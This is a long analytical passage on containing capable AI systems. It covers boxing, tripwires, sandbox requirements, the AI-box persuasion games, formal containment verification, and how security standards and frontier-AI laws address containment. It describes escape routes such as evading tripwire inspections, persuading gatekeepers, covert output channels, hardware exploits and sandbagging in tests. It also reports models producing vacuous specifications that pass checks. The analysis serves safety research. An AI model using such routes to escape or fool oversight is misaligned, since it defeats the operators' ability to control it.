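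Babcock and colleagues agree that limiting a system to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but they expect the limit to severely reduce its usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study. The discussion of *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* raises the extreme case, a box with no output at all. When asked how anyone would know that such a box worked, its proposer replied that if it had holes, the superintelligence would soon change the world dramatically. That test would reveal a failure too late for anyone to act on it, and a system with no output could not be used for anything.

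### Bostrom's capability controls

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats boxing as one of four methods of capability control, which prevent harm by limiting what a system can do. He contrasts these with motivation selection, which tries to shape what the system wants and is closer to what researchers now call alignment.

| Method | How it works | What it assumes about the system |
|---|---|---|
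| Boxing | Barriers and narrow channels restrict what gets out | It cannot find a channel that its builders overlooked, or persuade someone to open one |
| Incentives | The environment gives it reasons of its own to behave well | It wants the reward and cannot simply take it |
| Stunting | Developers limit its internal abilities | It cannot work out or rebuild what they withheld |
| Tripwires | A detector reacts to signs of a breach, for example by shutting it down | It cannot recognise the detector and avoid it |

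Bostrom divides boxing into physical and informational containment. Physical containment blocks routes out, for example by using a Faraday cage to block radio waves. Informational containment restricts what passes through the routes that remain. Of the four methods, only stunting reduces what the model itself can do.

All four assumptions get weaker as the system gets more capable, so Bostrom wants the controls in place early. As the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains in an account of the book, a system that is already superintelligent might have a decisive advantage over people, which might make it impossible to constrain.

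Stunting also depends heavily on measurement. Bostrom thinks it is hard to find a level of capability at which the system is useful but cannot improve itself beyond its developers' control. A developer who uses test scores to set that level will set it too high if the tests miss some of the system's capabilities.

Tripwires have a similar difficulty, which came up in *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One participant suggested making the system stop and wait for instructions after each 1% improvement in its results. Another replied that a harmless strategy might work best up to some point, after which a harmful one would work better. Every inspection before that point would find nothing wrong, and the system could then switch strategies and do the damage before the next one. Capability thresholds have the same weakness if developers test at intervals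 and abilities sometimes appear suddenly.

Bostrom regards capability control as at best a temporary supplement to getting the system's motives right. According to the post that opened the *Superintelligence 13* discussion, this is because boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, without offering a way to use its full abilities safely, and because somebody less careful may meanwhile build an unconstrained one. The first reason is persuasive for a system that people mean to keep in a box forever. But a box that holds for a year could still be valuable if researchers use the year to study the system.

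### A container for tests

Babcock and colleagues designed for that use. Their model is a series of pure, deterministic function calls, in which the same inputs always give the same outputs and nothing else changes. They derive six requirements from it:

- The container must block unintended channels in both directions. Besides the internet, these include radio interference, deleted files that are still on a disk, and anything the system can store from one test to the next.
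- The system must have no direct control over logs or debugging information. A programmer who inspects its state should see the real computation, whatever the system would prefer to show.
- Checks on its behaviour must be reliable. The system must not be able to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail.
- Researchers must be able to repeat a run exactly, so that they can add instruments and study suspicious behaviour again. Any randomness should come from a recorded starting number.
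- After a test, operators must be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state. The system must therefore never have the access it would need to rewrite firmware, the software built into devices.
- Experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware must not be able to signal to each other.

An air gap, the absence of any network connection, meets only part of the first requirement. It doesn't protect the logs or the hardware, and developers who find it inconvenient may connect the system to a network to get around a technical problem.

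Other mechanisms also have gaps. Memory-safe programming languages prevent many common bugs, but researchers had already used Rowhammer, a hardware effect, to corrupt a computer's memory from inside a JavaScript interpreter. People were still finding flaws in the leading sandboxes and virtual machines (software that runs one operating system inside another). Graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, share memory with the host computer without the protections that ordinary processors have. Babcock and colleagues also consider a system that breaks into its own process by "thinking about" a number too large for its code to handle.

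Babcock and colleagues recommend several layers, so that a system has to break the inner ones before it can probe the outer ones. Detectors in the outer layers would alert the developers to a breach, and they could then shut the system down before it got further. Turchin (2021) develops a similar scheme from the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, and offers it only as an addition to other safety measures. Layers help less if the system can bypass some of them, and Babcock and colleagues point out that outputs can bypass several at once. An image, for example, can hide a message to an accomplice or exploit a flaw in the program that displays it.

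In "The AGI Containment Problem" (2016), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy were as concerned about the burden on developers as about security, because they doubted that competing developers would accept the heavy restrictions in earlier proposals. They call a mechanism light if it takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the system or the work on it, and heavy if it severely reduces the system's usefulness. They thought that research at the time needed only light containment, but that this would probably be inadequate for a system with a demonstrated ability to improve itself. Their follow-up, "Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" (2017), covers how to sandbox programs of every level of intelligence to protect against leaks, social engineering and cyberattacks from inside the sandbox.

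Matching the container to the system is sensible, but the developer has to choose the container before testing the system, and underestimating the system's capabilities puts a dangerous system in a light container. Babcock and colleagues require a container to hold even against an unexpectedly intelligent system. This covers the case of an underestimate, but it pushes developers back towards the more expensive containers.

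### The AI-box role-plays

None of these mechanisms helps if an operator decides to let the system out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that a superintelligence could use text alone to persuade a person to release it. In 2002 he began testing the claim with a game where he played the AI and someone else played its gatekeeper.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the game's rules. Two players, one acting as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, exchange text for two hours, and the AI wins if the gatekeeper types a phrase that releases it. The AI player cannot offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the full two hours, and the release counts only if it is knowing and voluntary.

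Yudkowsky played five games, winning the first three and losing the last two. In the first two games, he promised the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they held out. According to Bloom and Multicore, Justin Corwin played 26 more with no time limit and won many but not all. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported two further wins and found Yudkowsky's rules lacking in several ways.

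The games are nearly useless as evidence of how often persuasion works. Yudkowsky's players approached him, while Corwin approached his own. Yudkowsky has not published the text of his games, so nobody else can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers, and he called the results anecdotal. Even if his five games were a random sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

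Some differences between the games and a real case made release more likely in the games. A gatekeeper who gave in lost only a few dollars, and the rules gave the gatekeeper sole authority and no colleagues to consult. Another difference made release less likely, since a human played the AI and had only a few hours. Still, some people who were sure they would refuse changed their minds after talking to another person. That is enough reason not to give anyone who converses with the system sole power to release it. Babcock and colleagues would go further and forbid two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence. Above a still higher level, they would treat even its log files with great care.

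### Containment verification

*Containment Verification*, a 2026 paper, describes a method for blocking effects without predicting them, which covers the software part of the boundary. Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents that supplies the agent's runtime. Because PocketFlow's code is short and conventional, people can prove properties of it that they cannot prove of a neural network.

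The method works as follows:

1. The programmers define a typed action interface, a fixed list of the kinds of action that a model may request and the details each one needs. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds. The framework's parser has to turn the model's output into one of these before anything else happens.
2. The framework converts each action into a boundary event, such as reading a file or calling a tool. If the policy forbids the action, the framework produces an event with no effect.
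3. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before the step, the action, the event and the state after it. For PocketFlow it requires that the agent read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools and take no more than a set number of steps.
4. A proof checker called Dafny represents the model as a procedure with no contents, which may return any action in the interface at any time. The proof therefore assumes nothing about the model's training, intelligence or aims.

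By the theorem, the condition Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …. To prove it, Moon and Varshney describe the framework in two ways, one simple and abstract, the other detailed and following how the program operates. They first prove that the abstract version always obeys the policy, then that the two versions start in matching states and that each step of the detailed version has a matching abstract step with the same action. Since a safe abstract step guarantees a safe detailed step, the result follows by induction for runs of any length.

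Suppose that the retailer from the earlier example also has a customer-service agent that can do three things: look up an order, refund an amount x, or send a message to a customer. The policy allows no refund above $50 and no more than $500 in refunds per day. Let T be the total refunded so far today, which starts at zero. The framework pays a refund only if x ≤ 50 and T + x ≤ 500, and then adds x to T. Any other refund request has no effect. T can therefore never exceed 500, whatever the model requests and in whatever order. Late in the day, the record might look like this:

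| Action the model requests | T before | Boundary event | T after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | $440 | $40 refund | $480 |
| Refund $300 | $480 | none | $480 |
| Refund $30 | $480 | none | $480 |
| Tell a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use | $480 | message sent | $480 |

The proof fully covers the first three rows. The fourth could start a fire, and the policy cannot forbid it. A rule can limit who receives messages, how long they are and how many the agent sends, but it cannot check whether a statement about a heater is true, because that depends on what the words mean. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee for this reason. An oracle does all its work through messages like this one, so the proof would offer almost no assurance against the harm its answers could cause.

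The policy can also be wrong. If the retailer's programmers forget to require that x be positive, a "refund" of minus $400 meets both conditions. It charges the customer $400 and frees another $400 of the daily limit. Dafny would accept the proof, because T still never exceeds 500. Moon and Varshney's own file rule, in the part of the proof they print, requires a file's path to start with the path of the workspace. On most computers a path can start there and then lead back up into other folders, so the rule confines the agent only if other code first resolves the path to the file's real location.

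Moon and Varshney found another such gap in their own tests. They had AI models write the formal specifications and proofs, which Dafny checked in about one to two and a half seconds each. One of the two agents they verified read documents from an approved list, but the policy template had a place to record only files and tool calls. When the AI models could see the agent's code, they left the record of tool calls empty. Because the record was empty, Dafny correctly confirmed that every recorded tool call was on the approved list, but nothing in the policy restricted which documents the agent read. The specification passed all three quality checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch empty proofs.

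Applying the theorem to a running system requires assuming that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed action interface, an assumption called effect exclusivity. If the agent can also reach the network directly, or exploit a flaw in the operating system, the theorem does not cover those actions. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw disclosed in April 2026 that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let a program gain higher privileges. They recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox to limit the damage from such bugs.

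Moon and Varshney emphasise that the guarantee does not weaken as models improve. That is true of the theorem, but effect exclusivity is a claim about real software and hardware, and a more capable model is better at finding where it fails. The proof still helps a great deal because it rules out attacks on the framework's own logic and identifies exactly what engineers still have to defend.

The design of the interface also involves a trade-off with usefulness. A short list of specific actions gives a strong guarantee. If one of the actions is "run this command", a proof can show that the framework passed on the command, but little about what the command does. Many people want agents because they can run commands. PocketFlow is deliberately minimal, and nobody yet knows how well the method will work for frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

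### Could safeguards hold against a superintelligence?

Writers on AI risk often assume that people cannot block every way a superintelligent agent might take control. *Option control* examines the strongest form of this assumption, that only another superintelligent agent could stop such an agent. On that view, better containers would be of little use against the most capable systems.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose the opposite hypothesis. They argue that a superintelligence would still be subject to limits from computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers could build safeguards on those limits. They aim to make an attack slow, resource-intensive and likely to be noticed, so that people have time to respond,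 but they don't promise perfect containment.

In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. If AIvan can invent new physics, they use a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused.

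A one-time pad shows that a limit can hold regardless of intelligence. Suppose the message has three letters and the key shifts each letter by a random amount. There are 26³, or 17,576, possible keys. An eavesdropper who tries them all will produce every possible three-letter message exactly once, with nothing to indicate which is right. A more intelligent eavesdropper would do no better, because the intercepted text contains no information about the message except its length.

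But this guarantee covers only the mathematics. According to the cryptographic-box proposal, one-time pads failed in an unexpected way during the Second World War. Alice and Bob also have to keep the key secret, and both know the message. More importantly, their problem is easier than containment. They want to keep AIvan from learning something, whereas the operators of a useful AI system want to receive its answers and act on them. Encryption can protect those answers in transit but can't make them safe to act on.

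Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as another channel and suggest requiring several of them to approve a sensitive action. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one person, and the chances are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of persuading three. If it could secretly make 100 such attempts on different groups, it would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. But secrecy is hard to maintain, because every failed attempt leaves at least one person who refused and can report it. This is a good argument against the simple picture from the role-plays, in which one gatekeeper decides alone. It is weaker if the same appeal works on everybody, or if the first person persuaded helps the AI persuade the others.

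The hypothesis also depends on installing the safeguards in time. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has already spread across the internet. Shutting down large parts of the network, for example, would severely disrupt essential services and would probably still miss some copies. Both papers can be right, but if they are, engineers would have little opportunity to improve a safeguard after it fails.

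Another optimistic argument, from online debates about sandboxing, is that boxing is much easier than most people suppose if developers control the system's inputs. Developers would remove its access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness, and train it only on data that reveals nothing about people or their computers. The system would then have no information about whom to persuade or what to attack. Supporters think these restrictions would reduce performance little or not at all, so even selfish developers would adopt them.

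Critics reply that the proposal would make a system much less useful for most of the work people want done. It could not cure cancer without detailed knowledge of human biology, or design a better computer chip without knowing how present factories work and what counts as an improvement. The proposal also rules out systems trained on large amounts of human text, including today's language models, because filtering out everything the text implies about people would be extremely hard. Even a set of abstract problems gives some information about whoever chose them.

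Formal mathematics suits this kind of box better than most fields because the system needs little information about the world and a small program can check its proofs. Operators could keep the proof inside the box and release only the checker's verdict, which is a single bit. They would then know that the theorem is true, but they could not learn anything from the proof.

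## What published standards and laws require

Most organisations adopt a published security standard rather than design a boundary from scratch, and an auditor checks whether they follow it. These standards limit what people and programs may access, and their main ideas are much older than AI agents. In the last few years, AI companies and legislators have also written rules that depend on what a model can do. A retailer that uses an AI agent deals mostly with security standards, while the company that trained the model also has to deal with the capability rules.

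### The NIST catalogue

NIST's catalogue of safeguards, usually known by its number, SP 800-53, contains over a thousand controls and optional enhancements. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Five of its controls bear directly on containment:

| Control | What it requires | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement (AC-3) | The system enforces approved permissions for information and resources | Low, moderate, high |
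| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | The system enforces a policy on where information may travel, internally and between connected systems | Moderate, high |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Users, and programs acting for them, get only the access their assigned tasks need | Moderate, high |
| Boundary protection (SC-7) | The system monitors and controls traffic at its outer boundary and at key internal ones | Low, moderate, high |
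| Covert-channel analysis (SC-31) | The organisation looks for possible covert channels and estimates how much each could carry | None |

The catalogue leaves many blanks for each organisation to fill in. AC-4, for example, requires an organisation to enforce its policy on information flow, but the organisation writes the policy. The retailer whose coding agent leaked customer records could have met this control with a rule that customer data must never reach an outside server, or with a policy that overlooked test data. An auditor who checked only enforcement would have passed either policy.

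Boundary protection is stricter in the moderate and high baselines, where the system must block all network traffic except what the organisation has specifically allowed. This would have stopped the retailer's leak only if the exception for installing packages had been narrow enough to exclude the publisher's server. Another enhancement, which is in none of the baselines, requires the organisation to prevent data from leaving without authorisation and to test this regularly.

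NIST's control on covert-channel analysis follows Lampson's advice to accept some leakage and limit its rate, and one of its enhancements lets an organisation set the limit. No NIST baseline includes this control, so an organisation can adopt the strictest baseline without knowing how fast a confined program could leak data.

None of these controls depends on capability in the AI sense. Least privilege depends on the task, so if the retailer switches to a much better model for the same task, it has no reason under AC-6 to change any permission. The catalogue requires a new risk assessment at intervals the organisation chooses, and whenever the system or its circumstances change enough to affect security. A better model arguably counts as such a change. However, the retailer's security staff might not notice if a supplier improves the model behind an unchanged interface or a user discovers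 a more effective prompt.

### NIST's plans for AI systems and agents

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project got this name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project still covers ordinary AI systems. NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. All were still in development in October.

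NIST has so far published only an outline of its overlay for predictive AI. The *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, though NIST invited other suggestions. If the agent overlays start from the same assumption, agents will lack reference monitors and covert-channel analysis unless NIST adds them separately.

The overlays' stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. That includes protecting a model's weights and training data from attackers, but not obviously finding out whether the model has become dangerous. The overlay for developers might come closer to covering this, because NIST has proposed linking that overlay's controls to separate draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models.

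A second NIST project concerns the identity of agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from February, propose applying existing standards to agents inside organisations. One of these is OAuth, which many websites already use to let one service act for a user on another. It works roughly as follows:

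1. The user approves certain actions, such as reading a calendar.
2. An authorisation server gives the agent a token that covers those actions.
3. The agent presents the token with each request.
4. The calendar service checks the token and refuses anything it does not cover.

The last step happens outside the agent, so an agent that ignores its instructions still cannot use a permission that the calendar service rejects. This is an advantage over the file-access checks that Pirch and colleagues found running with the same privileges as the code they were supposed to restrain.

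Booth and colleagues also consider Next Generation Access Control, a standard that can change permissions in response to events. The retailer could use something like it to withdraw the agent's right to install packages as soon as the agent reads customer data.

The concept paper leaves open how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, what it will need to do. It also leaves open how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and how to decide whether the user may see the result. These are the right questions, since the retailer's leak came from a combination of reasonable permissions.

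Another question is how agents could log their actions and intent so that nobody can alter the record. A tamper-proof log would be very useful for actions but less useful for intent, because it would also preserve any false statements of intent.

The project leaves out models that only produce text from their training and, at least at first, agents from untrusted outside sources. These limits make the project more manageable, but they confine it to the easier cases, where one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses.

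*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk by one of the paper's authors, reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of them, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments, with no practice guide yet. In a post based on the responses, NIST argues that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades, and that organisations should build on existing standards instead of returning to outdated practices. This is good advice, but it applies better to stolen credentials than to agents whose actions nobody can predict.

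NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which encourages industry standards for secure agents that can work together. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from several countries published joint guidance on agentic AI. Organisations can ignore this kind of guidance unless a contract or a law makes it binding.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of the companies that train the most capable models published safety frameworks describing how they will identify dangerous capabilities and respond to them. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. The second rule matters more for containment because a dangerous system can do harm before it is released.

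Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal form of such a commitment as an if-then rule with two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a test, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold. If the company cannot achieve that, it should pause development or deployment.

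The rule can fail without anyone breaking it. Suppose a company decides to strengthen security once a model can solve 50% of the tasks in a hacking test. Its testers get the model to solve 35%, so the company changes nothing. If a determined user with better tools could get it to solve 60%, the model has already passed the threshold.

Stelling and colleagues recommend building safety margins into thresholds because dangerous capabilities may appear without warning. A margin would also allow for weak testing. With a margin of m percentage points, the company acts once the measured score reaches 50 − m, and the rule works as long as the elicitation gap is no larger than m. In this example the gap is 25 points, so a margin of 10 would lower the trigger to 40% and the model would still not set off the safeguards. Nobody can be sure how large the margin should be, because the size of the gap is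 unknown.

Companies can also reassess models often. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for one after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. These rules accounted for elicitation improving after training ends, which NIST's catalogue does not. Both companies were free to rewrite their policies and have since done so.

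### How the frameworks scored

In a December 2025 paper, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. For each of the 780 judgements, the researchers recorded a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

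Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it using only existing practices, but would still fall well short of the standard.

Containment measures count towards the part of the score on treating risks, where the median was 21% and the combined best practices would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues use "containment" more narrowly than Babcock and colleagues do, to mean security controls that prevent anyone from stealing a model and prevent the model from copying itself to outside systems. A framework could therefore earn full marks for containment measures without limiting what an agent does through its tools, such as deleting a customer's files.

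Some other results matter at least as much for systems with growing capabilities. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and concentrated on a few familiar ones such as biological weapons and hacking. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their plans for responding to a loss of control over a model mostly described research still to be done. Many commitments had escape clauses, such as a promise that the company "may consider" pausing development.

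These scores measure written promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework commits it to, and that the scoring involves judgement. Companies also have good reasons not to publish security details, so a low score on containment measures is weak evidence that a company's sandboxes are poor. Low scores are much better evidence that outsiders cannot rely on the frameworks, which is a serious weakness because legislators have begun to build laws around them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as the centre of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

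### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

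The code's chapter on safety and security has the most detailed elicitation rules of any instrument here. It requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that the model hides its abilities during a test. The methods it lists include better prompts, more computation while the model runs, added tools and further training. At a minimum, the testers must match two standards:

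- They must be as good at elicitation as the misusers in the risk scenarios they are studying.
- They must give the model tools and surrounding software like those it will probably have in use.

This is much better than testing a bare model once. But the minimum depends on how the testers imagine misusers and future uses, so it doesn't cover a technique invented next year.

The code deals with that partly by requiring developers to reassess risks. A developer must explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think the explanation no longer holds. New tools or extra computation could make an update necessary even if the weights have not changed. The developer must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's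 capabilities and circumstances have not changed.

The code also regulates access. Its suggested safeguards include access gating, in which a model is released first to vetted users. Its security measures cover theft by outsiders and employees, as well as attempts by a model to copy its own weights to another computer. The code comes closer than the other instruments in force to linking what a model can do with what it can reach. But it is aimed at the company that makes the model, and a retailer that connects an agent to its customer database is not a signatory.

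### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data, so a model with a trillion weights would exceed California's threshold after about 17 trillion fragments. The threshold measures the computation used in training, which is little indication of what anyone could get the model to do afterwards.

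*What They Are Saying*, a release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, summarises the bill's main provisions: the largest companies must disclose their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and employees who raise concerns are protected. In its framework, a large developer must describe how it sets and tests capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and publish a report with each new or substantially modified model.

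The law also requires the framework to cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the controls meant to oversee it. A permission system based on customers would not address that risk.

However, SB 53 doesn't set a capability threshold, specify how hard testers must try to elicit a capability, or require a sandbox. A developer with a lax framework can comply by publishing it and following it. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The risk of a fine gives companies some reason to write vague promises, which are harder to break.

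New York and Illinois have followed with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The federal bills of December 2026

Three bills in Congress would go further: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the earlier Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would suspend state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

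MONITOR, a proposal from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent organisations, rather than the government, would check the models. This is access gating on the largest scale, because a refusal would keep the model from every customer. It would do less about harm a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

FRONTIER also relies on independent checkers, but it has no binding federal safety standards. Its July version required a report with every new or substantially modified frontier model, covering the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Large developers also had to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million, compared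 with $1 million under SB 53.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also listed a model "evading control" of its developer or user as a possible source of catastrophic risk. It excluded harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially. That exception is reasonable for a model that is merely part of a faulty product, but it could lead to long arguments about agents, which do nearly everything in combination with other software.

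The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. When its sponsors released an outline in November, one of them complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before any internal or external deployment. Testing before internal deployment would close much of the gap that MONITOR leaves. But the evaluators would have to run a model to test it, so they would need effective containment before they knew the model's capabilities.

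The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could encourage containment more effectively than a detailed rule, because a developer would pay for the damage even if the permissions it gave the model had seemed sensible. Liability works less well for damage that exceeds what the developer could pay.

Under another provision, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, could require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. By comparison, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their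 successors, a first step towards any such limit.

A limit on capability growth works only if tests measure capabilities accurately. Suppose CAISI allowed scores on a test to rise by no more than 10 points in six months. If the testers failed to draw out the system's full abilities, its measured score could stay within the limit while the score a skilled user could get from it rose by 30 points. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to audit but would not cover gains from better tools and algorithms, so CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit.

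Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill's biggest problem is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. It has not become law, and if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, it will have to start again in the next one.

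### The instruments compared

The table below applies the same four questions to each instrument. A dash means the main provisions do not address the question. The entries for the three bills cover the provisions Hashim and colleagues describe, with the reporting rule taken from FRONTIER's July version.

| Instrument | Who may use the model? | What may it reach? | What is it able to do? | When must someone assess it again? |
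|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Whoever the organisation authorises | Only what its tasks need, within a controlled boundary | — | At intervals the organisation chooses, and after significant changes |
| NIST overlays for AI (in development) | As in the catalogue | As in the catalogue, with controls chosen for AI systems | — | Not yet settled |
| NIST agent-identity project (proposal) | Identified users, linked to identified agents | Whatever the agent's authorisation covers | — | Open question of how permissions should change with context |
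| Company frameworks | Customers, subject to safeguards against misuse | Mostly limits on the movement of weights | Thresholds that the company chooses | Varies by company |
| EU code of practice | Vetted users first, where the risk calls for it | Security for weights, including against the model itself | Tests with state-of-the-art elicitation | When the case for safety weakens, and every six months for the most capable models |
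| California's SB 53 | — | Developer describes its protection of weights and its internal controls | Developer publishes its thresholds and tests | Framework yearly, with a report for each new or substantially modified model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Nobody, if the government blocks release | Liability for unintended actions against others | Government tests and standards, with possible limits on growth | Before internal or external deployment |
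| MONITOR Act (bill) | Nobody until the regulator approves release | — | Independent checks | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Nobody, if the government blocks the model | — | Independent checks, without binding federal standards | With each new or substantially modified model |

The NIST documents cover in detail what a system can access, but not what it is capable of doing. The laws and bills do nearly the opposite. An organisation could therefore comply with every rule that applies to it without anyone checking whether a particular model, with its present abilities, is safe with the permissions it has.

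### Whether access-control standards should cover capability

There is a good case for leaving access-control standards as they are, because an auditor can test whether a system meets them. Suppose the retailer has 200 resources, each allowing four kinds of operation. A script with the agent's credentials can try all 800 combinations in a few minutes and compare the results with the access matrix. The results will also hold for any model that later uses those credentials, whether it is honest, confused or hostile, as long as nobody changes the settings and the enforcement has no flaws. Capability tests cannot give the same assurance, because failing to draw out an ability does not show that the model lacks it.

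An organisation can also apply these standards without settling any argument about AI risk. A manager who thinks talk of escaping AI is absurd and one who is deeply worried about it can agree that the coding agent should not have access to the payment system. Auditors already know how to check for such access, and the retailer can remove it immediately.

The access matrix makes the standards testable, but it has a row for each subject and no place to record how skilled that subject is. Two agents with identical rows get the same treatment, even if one can find an unknown flaw in the database software and the other can barely write a query. The test with 800 combinations would give both the same result. It checks requests one at a time, so it would also miss harmful sequences of permitted actions.

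Adding a clause about capability to each control would not help much either, because most organisations that use the catalogue cannot measure capability. The retailer has no elicitation experts. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The retailer has no control over any of these factors.

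The critics are right that compliance with an access-control standard is poor evidence that a much more capable system is contained. That does not mean the standards have failed at their own job, which is to make sure that a system enforces the permissions people chose. SP 800-53, the European code and SB 53 contain no rule that connects a developer's capability tests to the access controls of the organisations using its models. Such a rule could require every organisation to review its permissions and its boundary before switching to a new model that the developer's tests showed was much better at finding software flaws.

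A rule like this would also require developers to share more than they do now. Under the European code, developers send the full safety report to the AI Office, not to customers. FRONTIER's July version would have let developers redact their published reports to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Both arrangements have sound reasons, since criminals could use a detailed account of what a model can break into. But they mean the retailer may never see the test result that should have made it change the agent's permissions.

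## Experiments on drawing out capabilities that designers did not measure

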